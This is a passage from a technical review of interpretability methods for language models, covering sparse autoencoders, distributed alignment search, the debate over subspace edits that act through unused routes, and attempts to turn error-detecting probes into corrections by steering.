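To recover the log-probabilities, Liu and colleagues train a modified sparse autoencoder. A standard sparse autoencoder encourages most feature values to be close to zero, where zero means that the feature is inactive. But a log-probability of zero means that the probability is 1, so the concept is certainly present. They therefore apply an approximate exponential to each feature and encourage the result to be close to zero for most concepts. They don't use the exact exponential because it made training unstable.

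They tested the method on 27 concepts, using pairs of words that differ only in the concept being tested. For each concept, they trained a linear probe and correlated its output with the matching autoencoder feature. The best version of their method reached correlations of roughly 0.70 to 0.80 across five models, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for standard sparse autoencoders. In a simulation with five interdependent concepts, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.64, respectively. The new features also tended to give better classifiers on 113 datasets with few training examples, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

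The theorem guarantees a linear mixture but not that there is only one way to undo it. Sparsity can make the solution unique under further conditions, but Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models meet them. Their main test also uses a probe as the standard of success, so it shows how well a feature reads a concept, not whether its decoder column changes the concept. In another test, they replaced 10,000 Pythia-70M activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, and the model's predictions changed less than with standard sparse autoencoders. That measures how much the whole set of features preserves but doesn't test editing a single concept.

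## What do learned low-rank interventions recover, and does the model use it?

Probes, variance ratios and ICA find directions using only stored activations, so later layers may not respond to those directions. Researchers can instead run the later layers during the search and keep the directions along which edits change the output as intended. This excludes directions with no effect, but the edits may work through a route the network doesn't normally use.

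### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced by Geiger and others in 2023, starts from a hypothesis about a variable that the network computes on the way to its answer. For example, GPT-2 Small usually completes "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. One hypothesis is that the network computes whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening sentence, then outputs the name in the other position.

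To find where the network represents this position, DAS trains on many pairs of prompts:

1. Take a target prompt that mentions Mary before John and a source prompt that mentions John before Mary. John is the repeated name in both.
2. Multiply both activations by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates the axes but preserves lengths and angles.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated target activation with those of the source, then undo the rotation.
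4. Let the network finish. If those k coordinates hold the position, the network should now pick the name in the wrong place and answer "John".
5. Measure how far the output is from this prediction and adjust R by gradient descent. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Only the first k rows of R affect the result. If the columns of U are those rows and P = UUᵀ, the edit is the interchange intervention from the first section, h′ = h − Ph + Ph_source. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of pairs for which the edited network gives the predicted answer.

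*Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes an early success with a small network trained on a task called hierarchical equality. The network takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither, as opposed to in only one. Its weights did not reveal how it did this. After a learned change of coordinates, the network corresponded to an algorithm that checks each pair separately and then compares the two results.

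### Low-rank finetuning

Low-rank representation finetuning (LoReFT), which Wu and others introduced in 2024, learns an edit that needs no source input:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

Here R has r perpendicular rows of length one, and training sets R, the matrix W and the vector b. Rh gives the activation's current coordinates in the subspace, and Wh + b gives the coordinates that replace them. For the toy activation h = (2, 1) from the first section and R = (0.6, 0.8), the current coordinate is 2. If Wh + b equals 5, the edit adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) and produces (3.8, 3.4). This is the same as steering with a strength of 3, except that LoReFT computes the strength separately for each activation.

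Training adjusts the edit until the network produces the desired responses. This can create a new behaviour as well as activate one the network already has, so a successful edit isn't evidence that the network was already using the subspace.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a steering benchmark and a rank-one version, ReFT-r1, which learns a single vector w for both detecting a concept and steering towards it. A token's detection score is w·h, with negative values set to zero. During training, the edit adds w to every activation, multiplied by the average of the highest few scores in the text. The loss rewards responses that express the concept and penalises the remaining scores, so that only a few tokens score highly. After training, researchers steer by adding a multiple of w, as they would with a mean difference.

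The benchmark covers 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, the methods could train on 72 responses that express it and 72 that don't. The mean difference was among the best methods for detection, and ReFT-r1 was competitive with it. Prompting was best for steering, followed by finetuning, and ReFT-r1 was the only single-vector method that came close to them. Sparse autoencoders did worse than both ReFT-r1 and the mean difference on both tasks.

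A single vector can therefore read and steer reasonably well if its training includes the later layers. But w only has to be a good compromise between the two tasks, so the best reading and steering directions may still differ.

### Seventy-three dimensions that carry an answer

A low-rank edit can also work without a gradient search. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 worked examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new item. They also made corrupted prompts by breaking the pattern in the examples, for instance by shuffling the answers.

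They recorded the last token's activation at layer 30 and paired it with the output-matrix vector for the first token of the correct answer. Then they computed the covariance between the two across 34 relations and kept the leading 73 of 4,096 directions, which accounted for 98% of the squared covariance. Finally, they ran the corrupted prompt and copied part of the intact prompt's activation into that run.

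| Part copied from the intact run | Accuracy | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole activation | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| The 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |

With the intact prompt, accuracy was 66.0%. In another test, Tang and colleagues took items that appear in two relations and copied the subspace component from a run on one relation into a run on the other. The model then gave the answer for the copied relation 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% without an edit, 2.3% with a random subspace of the same rank, and 3.3% with a subspace estimated from unrelated relations.

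Tang and colleagues describe their subspace as equivalent to the leading directions of a linear probe with many outputs. This is strictly true only if activations vary equally in every direction, because a probe also corrects for the activations' covariance. Their subspace is closer to a mean difference for a concept with many values, and it is built the same way as the subspace in spectral attribute removal. One can therefore find an effective subspace from stored activations alone, as long as one keeps enough directions, since a single direction could hardly carry the answers to 34 relations.

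It is less clear that the subspace represents a relation. Layer 30 is near the end of the model's 32 layers, and Tang and colleagues fitted the subspace to the output vectors of the answers, so it may only encode the answer the model has already computed. The swaps between relations don't rule this out, because the source run was about to output the same item's answer under the other relation.

Copying the component from a different item would help show whether the subspace carries the relation or the answer. Suppose the model is about to name the language of Japan, and the copied component comes from a prompt for the capital of France. The model should answer "Tokyo" if the subspace carries the relation and "Paris" if it carries the answer.

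### An edit that works through an unused route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) raised the main objection to treating a successful subspace edit as a discovery about the network. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 or 1 depending on the concept, but has no effect on later layers. The second would affect later layers if it changed, but it is 0 for every input, so the network doesn't use the concept.

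Suppose we now exchange the component along v = (1, 1)/√2. The target activation is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0), so their components along v are −0.71 and 0.71. The edit adds the difference, 1.41, times v, which equals (1, 1). The result is (0, 1), and the output changes because the second coordinate has moved from 0 to 1. Exchanging the whole activation, or either coordinate alone, leaves the second coordinate at 0 and the output unchanged.

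Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate causally disconnected and the second dormant. The direction v combines the two. The first coordinate differs between the inputs, and the edit adds half of that difference to the second coordinate, where it affects later layers.

A search that rewards changes in the output will tend to find such directions. Let Δ be the source activation minus the target activation, and let g be the gradient of the output. If the output responds linearly, exchanging the component along a unit vector v changes it by

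(Δ·v)(g·v),

while exchanging the whole activation changes it by g·Δ. The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between Δ and g. If the angle between them is θ, its effect is |Δ||g|(1 + cos θ)/2, compared with |Δ||g| cos θ for the whole activation. When Δ and g are perpendicular, the whole exchange does nothing, but the best single direction still achieves half of |Δ||g|, which is the largest effect possible at any angle. In the example, |Δ| is 2 and |g| is 1, so the effect is 1.

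### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small's handling of names. Wang and others had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. The feed-forward block in layer 8 seemed to contribute very little.

This block multiplies its 3,072 hidden values by an output matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in these hidden values and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They split each direction into a part that affects later computation and a part that doesn't. Every part of the residual stream affects something downstream, so there they counted a part as affecting later computation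 only if three of the heads known to use the position read it.

The table shows how far each exchange reduced the log-odds of the correct name over the repeated one. A value above 100% means that, on average, the exchange made the repeated name more likely than the correct one. The last column shows how often exchanges in the residual stream switched the answer.

| Part exchanged | Feed-forward block | Residual stream | Answers switched, residual stream |
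|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that is read | 13.5% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the part that is ignored | 0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the feed-forward block, exchanging only the component along the learned direction reduces the model's preference for the correct name by almost half, while exchanging the whole activation slightly strengthens it. Most of the reduction disappears when the direction lacks the part that the output matrix maps to zero. In the residual stream, the learned direction reduces the preference with or without that part, and exchanging the whole activation also reduces it. The learned direction has the larger effect there, which is possible under the formula above whenever Δ and g aren't parallel.

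The test prompts used new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so memorised training examples don't explain the result in the feed-forward block. Makelov and colleagues also found the effect with subspaces of 100 dimensions. When they replaced the block's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore weak evidence of what the block learned in training.

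They expect the effect to be common. Suppose one component writes a concept into the residual stream and a later component reads it. A feed-forward block between them receives the concept as part of its input, so its hidden values usually vary with the concept, including along dimensions that the output matrix ignores. The output matrix can also write in almost any direction, including the one that the later component reads. Both conditions for the effect are then met even if the block plays no part in the task.

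This could also explain why, as Hase and others reported, ROME can edit a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it. ROME makes a rank-one change to a block's output matrix. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues learned directions that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of the direction. They then showed that ROME is nearly equivalent to a one-dimensional edit of this kind in layers 20 to 35. If the edit can work through a route the model doesn't normally use, its success doesn't show where the fact was stored.

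### A reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that the effect is an ordinary fact about how networks distribute information and that the evidence for it in GPT-2 is weak.

Their first argument uses a small network from the original paper. The network maps an input x to the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues say the network uses the third coordinate, and they regard the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 as illusory. But exchanging along that direction has the same effect on the output as exchanging the third coordinate.

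Wu and colleagues apply the test, which keeps only the part of a direction that affects the output, here the part along (0, 2, 1). For the third coordinate, (0, 0, 1), this part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a target input of 1 and a source input of 5, exchanging the third coordinate gives an output of 5. Exchanging with the shorter vector gives only 1.8, so the output changes by a fifth of the intended amount. They conclude that the test rejects the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as sound.

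However, the calculation depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues use unit vectors, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length one brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues incorrectly state that rescaling would make the loss larger in this network. But the supposedly illusory direction also passes after rescaling, because its readable part lies along the same line. The test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, so the broader criticism still holds.

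Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in such a small network, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the two directions. They argue that in a language model, a similar rotation would have to mix the hidden values of a feed-forward block with the residual stream. Their argument therefore depends on treating these components as separate units, which they defend by pointing out that attention heads and feed-forward blocks tend to have different functions.

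The second argument is that real inputs produce activations in only a small part of the space, and there is no reason for that part to be perpendicular to the dimensions that later weights ignore. Swapping activations between real inputs, even for individual neurons, will therefore usually change some ignored dimensions too. This is a good reason not to reject a direction merely because it has an ignored part. But most of the effect did depend on the ignored part in GPT-2's feed-forward block, though not in the residual stream.

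Wu and colleagues also think the effect in the feed-forward block is too small to count. Exchanging along the learned direction switched the answer in only 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the original problems. They report interchange accuracies of around 85% in their own work. They add that log-odds can halve without changing behaviour, as when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

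That example is not typical of GPT-2 on this task. On average, the model favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in log-odds would lower this to about 6.5 to 1. The model would usually still give the same answer, but with much less confidence. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a shift matters because several components normally contribute to the answer, and three shifts of this size would change it.

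The reply is most convincing about the fact-editing experiment. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, without testing whether it transferred to others. Such a direction might only represent "return the answer from the source prompt". Wu and colleagues recommend training on many pairs and testing on different ones. In the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) suggest that the effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. They still call the effect an illusion, and their co-authors include Atticus Geiger, who developed DAS and co-wrote the reply.

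Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the position of the repeated name and got similar results. A single direction had an interchange accuracy of 11% in the residual stream before layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention block, 4% in its feed-forward block, and 70% in the residual stream after the layer. Every individual head scored 0%, so the information seems to be spread over several heads. The two groups therefore agree that attention supplies the position at layer 8 and that the feed-forward block contributes little. They disagree about what it means that a direction inside the feed-forward block can still shift the answer.

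### Checking whether an edit found or created a route

Several controls can help distinguish a subspace that the network uses from one that affects the output only when edited. The table shows how much each edit changes the output in three small networks. In the first, later layers use the coordinate that carries the concept. The second is the two-coordinate example above, where later layers don't use that coordinate. The third is the three-coordinate network with inputs of 1 and 3, edited along (1, 1, 0)/√2.

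| Part exchanged | Concept read | Concept ignored | Three coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Whole activation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Everything except the learned direction | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Readable part of the learned direction | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The last three edits all reveal when the network ignores the concept. Exchanging everything except the learned direction has the opposite effect on the output from exchanging the learned direction, so the two effects cancel. If the response in GPT-2's feed-forward block were linear, exchanging everything else would raise the log-odds of the correct name by about 55%, because the reductions from the learned direction and from everything else must add up to −8%.

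The block might therefore contain two subspaces that represent the position and cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because almost exact cancellation would have to occur in many blocks. The success with random weights is also evidence against it.

No control in the table detects a problem in the three-coordinate network. Both directions reproduce the correct output, and both produce hidden activations that no real input produces. Exchanging along (1, 1, 0)/√2 makes the second coordinate nonzero, and exchanging the third coordinate makes it differ from the first. Without a reason to prefer one set of coordinates, the question of which direction the network uses may have no answer.

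Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers pass forward at that token goes through it. This reduces the risk of exploiting a block that the task bypasses. It doesn't guarantee a unique direction, since everything in the three-coordinate network also passes through its hidden layer and the direction there still isn't unique.

A random subspace of equal rank is a weaker control than it seems. If Δ and g are perpendicular in 3,072 dimensions, the best direction has about 1,500 times the typical effect of a random one, even though exchanging the whole activation has no effect. Beating random subspaces shows that the direction matters, but a direction that activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use will beat them too. Repeating the whole search where it should fail, such as in a block with random weights, is more informative.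 If that search also succeeds, the original success is weak evidence.

Testing on new inputs is essential because DAS fits so many parameters. A single direction in GPT-2's feed-forward block has 3,072 entries, and Makelov and colleagues found that about 500 training examples were enough to learn one. The new inputs should differ in wording as well as in names or facts. Such a test guards against memorisation, but the direction in the feed-forward block passed one.

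Tang and colleagues' subspace does well on most of these controls. Exchanging the whole activation works, exchanging the complement has no effect, and exchanging random or unrelated subspaces does little. Tang and colleagues also didn't choose the directions by their effect on the output, so no search could have favoured a route the model doesn't use. It is still uncertain what the subspace represents.

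Researchers can also trace which parts of the network write to a subspace and which parts read from it. In GPT-2's residual stream, the learned direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affected the attention of the name-copying heads. A typical value for random directions would be about 0.04. The heads in layers 7 and 8 that supply the position also write to the learned direction. This evidence doesn't depend on whether the exchange succeeds.

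### How flexible can the search be?

DAS only rotates the activation and exchanges some of the coordinates. A nonlinear map might find concepts that don't lie in a flat subspace. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, sufficiently powerful maps can match any neural network to any algorithm. In that case, we couldn't learn anything about how the network works from a perfect match.

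If every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough map could work as a lookup table. It could put any variable the researcher likes in its first coordinate and, after an exchange, translate the new coordinates into an activation that leads to the desired output. The map would then perform the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

Restricting the map to rotations prevents this, but it also assumes that the network represents concepts linearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* argues that without this restriction, we have no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

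High rank causes a milder version of the same problem. If the rank k equals the full width of the activation, the exchange replaces the whole activation, whatever the rotation. High interchange accuracy is therefore more informative at low rank, and researchers should report how accuracy changes as rank increases.

### Comparing the methods on one concept

No published study seems to compare a probe, a generalised eigenvalue subspace, ICA and a learned low-rank edit on the same concept. AxBench tests a probe, the mean difference, the leading principal component, sparse autoencoders and ReFT-r1 on the same concepts, but not variance ratios or ICA. Emneby and colleagues compared least-squares and ridge probes with DAS, and found that the ridge probe chosen by intervention came close to the direction learned with DAS.

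A fair comparison would give each method the same examples, rank and limit on side effects. It would also convert the reading directions from the probe, the eigenvalue method and ICA into displacements before steering with them. Otherwise, the learned edit might perform better only because it was trained to write to the activation.

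## If a probe detects a model's error, where must a correction act?

Researchers can train a probe to separate a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. Such error probes often do better than chance, sometimes before the model starts writing its answer. But in most published tests, pushing the activation toward the side where the right answers lie hasn't corrected wrong answers.

### One label covers many different errors

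Suppose a model answers questions with four options, and its activation has one coordinate per option, equal to 1 for the option it will choose and 0 for the others. If its right answers are spread evenly across the four options, and its wrong answers are too, each coordinate averages 0.25 in both groups, so the mean difference between right and wrong answers is zero along all four coordinates. A probe may still detect errors from something else in the activation, such as a sign of low confidence, but steering along the probe's direction doesn't change which option the model chooses.

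No other fixed vector does much better. A vector that raises option B corrects some errors on questions whose answer is B, but makes some right answers wrong on the rest. If the vector is large enough, the model always answers B and is right 25% of the time. A correction therefore has to depend on the question, unless the right answers have something in common. They probably do on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers tend to repeat popular misconceptions. Li, Patel and colleagues did make answers on TruthfulQA more truthful with fixed vectors.

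### Failures on trivia, medicine and code

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried to correct the answers of seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, to 500 trivia questions. Their probes had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73. They steered each model by adding the mean difference, computed within the principal components that the probe used, just before the first answer token at the layer where the probe worked best. They tried six strengths between −3 and 3 standard deviations on each model, and none of the 42 combinations corrected any wrong answers.

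A rate of exactly zero is suspicious. It stayed at zero even when the models sampled their answers, although resampling from an unedited model normally corrects some wrong answers. An edit that had no effect would produce this result if the random seed were fixed. Roy and colleagues don't report how many answers changed, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the direction has no causal role or the edit was badly calibrated.

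*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) examines errors that Llama-3.1-8B makes on medical exam questions even though it answers the same question correctly in at least six of ten sampled attempts. Liu calls these errors overthinking. A probe distinguished them from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy. Accuracy was only 71.6% for distinguishing them from other errors, where always guessing the larger class gives 66.7%.

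Liu then tried 29 settings on a test set of 1,273 questions. The settings covered mean differences, probe weights, edits at up to five layers at once, subspaces of rank 1, 3 and 5, and vectors computed from the end of the prompt instead of the end of the answer. None reliably raised accuracy. Steering along the mean difference for the kind of error the method detected, such as overthinking, changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 2.4). Steering along the direction shared by all kinds of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

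Two controls show that the edits reached the output. The same code could steer refusal, and in three settings Liu examined in detail, 38% to 56% of the answers changed. Many changed as expected from the four-option example, with one option coming to make up 33% to 52% of all answers.

But the study can't rule out a modest benefit. Majority voting over ten samples corrects every overthinking error by definition, and it raised overall accuracy by 7.4 points. An edit with a third of that benefit would gain about 2.5 points, close to the upper end of the confidence interval. Liu argues that 29 results near zero make such a gain extremely unlikely, but the settings share questions and use related vectors, so they aren't 29 independent tests.

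Ablating the mean-difference direction for overthinking at one layer also did harm, correcting 131 answers but making 177 correct ones wrong. Ablating random directions made almost no difference on average. Liu takes this as a sign that the direction overlaps with activity the model needs for reasoning, but notes that the model may need the direction itself to answer correctly.

The pattern is similar for computer code. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied six diffusion language models, which write a program by repeatedly revising a partly masked text instead of adding one token at a time. Given a passing and a failing attempt at the same problem, mean-difference probes scored the passing one higher about 68% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. DiffuCoder-7B, one of the six, passed the tests 43.3% of the time without steering and 42.9%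 with steering in random directions. Steering it toward the passing side lowered the rate to 38.8%, and steering it toward the failing side lowered it to 29.8%.

Pushing the model along this direction changes its output, but mainly for the worse. Miglani and colleagues suggest that failing programs need different repairs, such as changing a loop condition, adding a missing update or using another algorithm. A single average direction can damage a working program without supplying any of these repairs.

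In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied a model that passes each token through the same layers four times. A probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758 on logic questions. Some of that reflects question difficulty, but given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe still scored the right one higher 74% of the time. Kirin tried steering along directions from probes, branching from perturbed activations, running extra passes on questions that the probe marked as hard, and training a small adapter, but none of these improved the answers.

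### Getting the model to refuse

Some studies count an edit as successful when the model stops giving a wrong answer, which is easier than getting it to give the right one. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. These questions have no right answer, so the model should decline. From layer 5 onward, a probe perfectly separated 50 invented names from 50 real ones, yet the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about the invented ones.

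The detection direction and the refusal direction both come from the model's output matrix. The detection direction is the average output vector of cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", minus the average for confident ones such as "The". The refusal direction is the average for words like "cannot", minus the average for words like "Yes". The cosine between the two directions is 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. That cosine is small, but it is nearly six standard deviations above the average for random directions in a space of the same width.

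The word lists could account for nearly all of the cosine between the two directions. "I" is positive in both directions, "The" is negative in both, and "It" is positive in one and negative in the other. If the output vectors of different words were perpendicular and equally long, these shared words alone would give a cosine of 0.11. They may also explain why the cosine is between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models tested and is the same before and after instruction tuning.

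A detection direction computed as a mean difference in activations had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction, and steering with it made the model invent more answers. The detection direction from the output matrix worked better. Adding it at layers 20 to 25 cut invented answers from about 70% to 40% and caused no refusals on the 50 real names.

Galeone and colleagues also rotated this direction 15 degrees toward the refusal direction. On a harder set of questions, steering with the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones. The steered model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things. It isn't clear that the rotation helped, because they didn't test the unrotated direction on this set. On an earlier set of 20 invented names, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave a refusal rate between 80% and 90%,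 compared with 60% without steering.

They also warn against using the cosine to predict whether a behaviour can be steered. In the same model, a vector from the output matrix removed unwanted code formatting from every answer, even though it was nearly perpendicular to the mean difference for that formatting.

Sadeghi and Becker tested abstention and correction together on 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset. They let their three models answer "I don't know" and collected six answers to each question, one from the model's most likely tokens and five sampled at random. They steered along the mean difference between questions with no right answer among the six and questions with at least one. The table shows the effects on different kinds of question. In each model, the random direction had the same side effect on neutral text as the mean difference did at a moderate strength.

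| Result of steering toward "unknown" | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| More abstention on uncertain errors | 44 points | 30 points | 18 points |
| More abstention on confident errors | 5 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| More abstention on right answers | 7 points | 3 points | 1 point |
| Reachable errors that became right | 11% | 3% | 3% |
| The same with a random direction | 6% | 6% | 9% |

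An uncertain error is a wrong answer that appeared in at most two of the five samples, and a confident error is one that appeared in at least four. For both kinds, none of the six answers was right. A reachable error is a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly in at least one sample. Each model made only 33 to 71 reachable errors, so those percentages are rough, but they don't suggest that steering retrieved facts. Sadeghi and Becker think any push can change a nearly tied answer.

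There was little reason to expect more from this direction. The model had abstained on between 68% and 92% of the questions with no right answer, so the mean difference mostly represents whether the model will abstain. The confident errors are more worrying, because the edit rarely turned them into abstentions and users are least likely to catch them.

### Moving the model's choice

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, by Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), separates the direction for reading the right answer from the direction for changing the model's choice. They train two probes on the same activation, each of which gives one score per option. The knowledge probe predicts the right option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. Their edit, called KAPPA, changes the activation so that the prediction probe gives the scores that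 the knowledge probe gave before the edit.

Let the columns of W_know and W_pred be the weights of the two probes, and let s_know and s_pred be their scores, including any constant terms. The smallest edit that makes the scores match is

h′ = h + W_pred(W_predᵀW_pred)⁻¹(s_know − s_pred).

Suppose there are two options, A and B, and each probe gives one score, positive for A and negative for B. The knowledge probe reads the first coordinate of the activation, and the prediction probe reads the second. An activation of (3, −1) means A is right but the model will choose B. KAPPA adds (0, 4) to get (3, 3), and the model should now choose A. Moving any distance along the knowledge probe's direction, (1, 0), would have left the second coordinate at −1. For another question with an activation of (−2, 1), the same rule adds (0, −3). Since one edit raises the second coordinate and the other lowers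 it, no fixed vector could replace both.

The table compares KAPPA at six layers with steering along a fixed mean difference. The last column shows the accuracy of the knowledge probe by itself. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, here with four answer choices, and BBQ-Age tests for age stereotypes.

| Benchmark | Model | No edit | Fixed vector | KAPPA | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
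| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 62.3% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.8% | 61.1% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| BBQ-Age | Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 65.8% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
| BBQ-Age | Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.2% | 84.3% | 85.5% | 92.5% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.6% | 32.9% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| GSM8K | Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.8% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 50.3% |

KAPPA can fall short because the knowledge probe is wrong or because the edit doesn't change the model's choice. On GSM8K in Llama, KAPPA is already as accurate as the knowledge probe, so better answers would probably need a better probe. On TruthfulQA in Qwen, the weak point is the edit, because the probe is right on 80.1% of questions but the model's answer after the edit matches the probe's on only 67.3%.

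KAPPA moves the activation along the prediction probe's weights, which form a filter. Earlier sections showed that a filter can be a poor direction for an edit, so converting the weights into a displacement might move the model's choice more effectively. KAPPA's effect also depends on how many layers it edits. On questions about religious stereotypes, it raised Llama's accuracy from 67.6% to 76.5% with three layers but only to 68.8% with six.

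Park and colleagues train the knowledge probe on the benchmark's own answers, so it could learn regularities of the benchmark as well as what the model knows. In BBQ, "undetermined" is the right answer to about half the questions. Llama chose it 13% to 27% of the time, and the knowledge probe chose it 38% to 51%. Much of the probe's advantage could come from learning how often that option is right. On exam questions in science and social science, where such a regularity is less likely, the probe was within 0.6 points of the models' own accuracy, so there was little or nothing for an edit to recover.

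KAPPA's gains shrink when the model has no answer options to choose from. When Qwen answered TruthfulQA questions without answer options, using the probes from the multiple-choice version, KAPPA raised accuracy from 41.7% to 44.2%. On GSM8K, accuracy fell slightly, from 91.6% to 90.7%.

On the three benchmarks where models and knowledge probes disagreed most, the two probes' subspaces were separated by an average principal angle of 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and nearly 90 degrees in later ones, compared with 88.7 degrees for random subspaces. The subspaces overlap well above chance in the middle layers, where KAPPA mainly acts. In Llama, the angle was wider on benchmarks where the model disagreed more with the knowledge probe, with a rank correlation of 0.98 across eight benchmarks. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the disagreement has a geometric basis. But when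 a model is right 91% of the time, the two probes share 91% of their labels and will be similar for that reason alone.

If the aim is only to answer multiple-choice questions, one can skip the edit and report the knowledge probe's choice. The probe was at least as accurate as the best version of KAPPA in 11 of 12 model-benchmark combinations. KAPPA is more useful as evidence that an edit can change a model's choice if the edit is computed for each question and acts along directions that predict the choice.

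### Correcting the output probabilities

A correction can act on the model's output probabilities and leave the activation unchanged. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) train a small nonlinear probe to predict how much the model's probability for an option must change to reach its ideal value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. They add this prediction to the model's probability. If the model gives A 0.5 and B 0.3, and the probe predicts corrections of −0.2 and 0.2, the answer changes from A to B.

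A probe trained on two sets of questions was applied to others without retraining. In Mistral-7B, accuracy on school science questions rose from 63.1% to 73.5%. The paper calls the method steering, but the later layers run unchanged. The result shows that activations contain information that can improve answers, and that this information carries over to new kinds of question. It isn't evidence that editing the activation would work.

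### Repair outside the dominant faithful subspace

Models that describe images often mention objects that aren't there. One remedy is to delete the activation's component along directions associated with these mistakes, but accurate descriptions may use the same directions. *From Suppression to Repair* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) changes that component instead of deleting it.

They use 5,000 images, each with one accurate and one faulty description, and record the activation at the end of every description. For each group, they find the few leading directions that account for most of the activations' squared length. They then remove from the faulty group's leading directions any component that lies in the accurate group's leading subspace. The strongest of the remaining directions form the repair subspace. An edit in this subspace therefore doesn't change an activation's component in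 the accurate group's leading subspace.

Inside the repair subspace, they fit a Gaussian to each group and compute the map that turns the faulty Gaussian into the accurate one with the least average squared movement. In one dimension, this map is

T(z) = μ_F + (σ_F/σ_H)(z − μ_H),

where μ_F and σ_F are the mean and standard deviation for accurate (faithful) descriptions, and μ_H and σ_H are those for faulty (hallucinated) ones. Suppose accurate descriptions have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and faulty ones have mean 4 and standard deviation 2. An activation at 6 moves to 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Deleting the component would move it to 0, below the average for accurate descriptions.

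The method moves an activation only part of the way to its target if the activation already looks accurate. In this example, an activation at 1 has a target of −0.5. It is about six times as likely under the accurate Gaussian as under the faulty one, so at full strength the method moves it only about 14% of the distance, to 0.79. The edit therefore depends on the input, as in KAPPA.

In three image models, the method reduced the share of captions that mention an object not in the image by a relative 13.9% to 46.8%. A standard measure of caption quality rose by a relative 28% on average, and scores on a general test of image understanding rose by 6%. Mentioning fewer objects can also reduce these errors, but the gains in caption quality and image understanding suggest that the edit did more than that.

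These gains come from the subspace, the map and the partial movement together, so they don't by themselves show that the choice of subspace matters. Zhao and colleagues do report that, on new examples, accurate and faulty descriptions differed more clearly in the repair subspace than in the dominant subspace of the accurate ones. Their remedy also suits an error that recurs in a similar form. Leaving out an invented object improves a caption, but a wrong answer to a medical question has to be replaced with a specific answer.

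### What could explain the failures?

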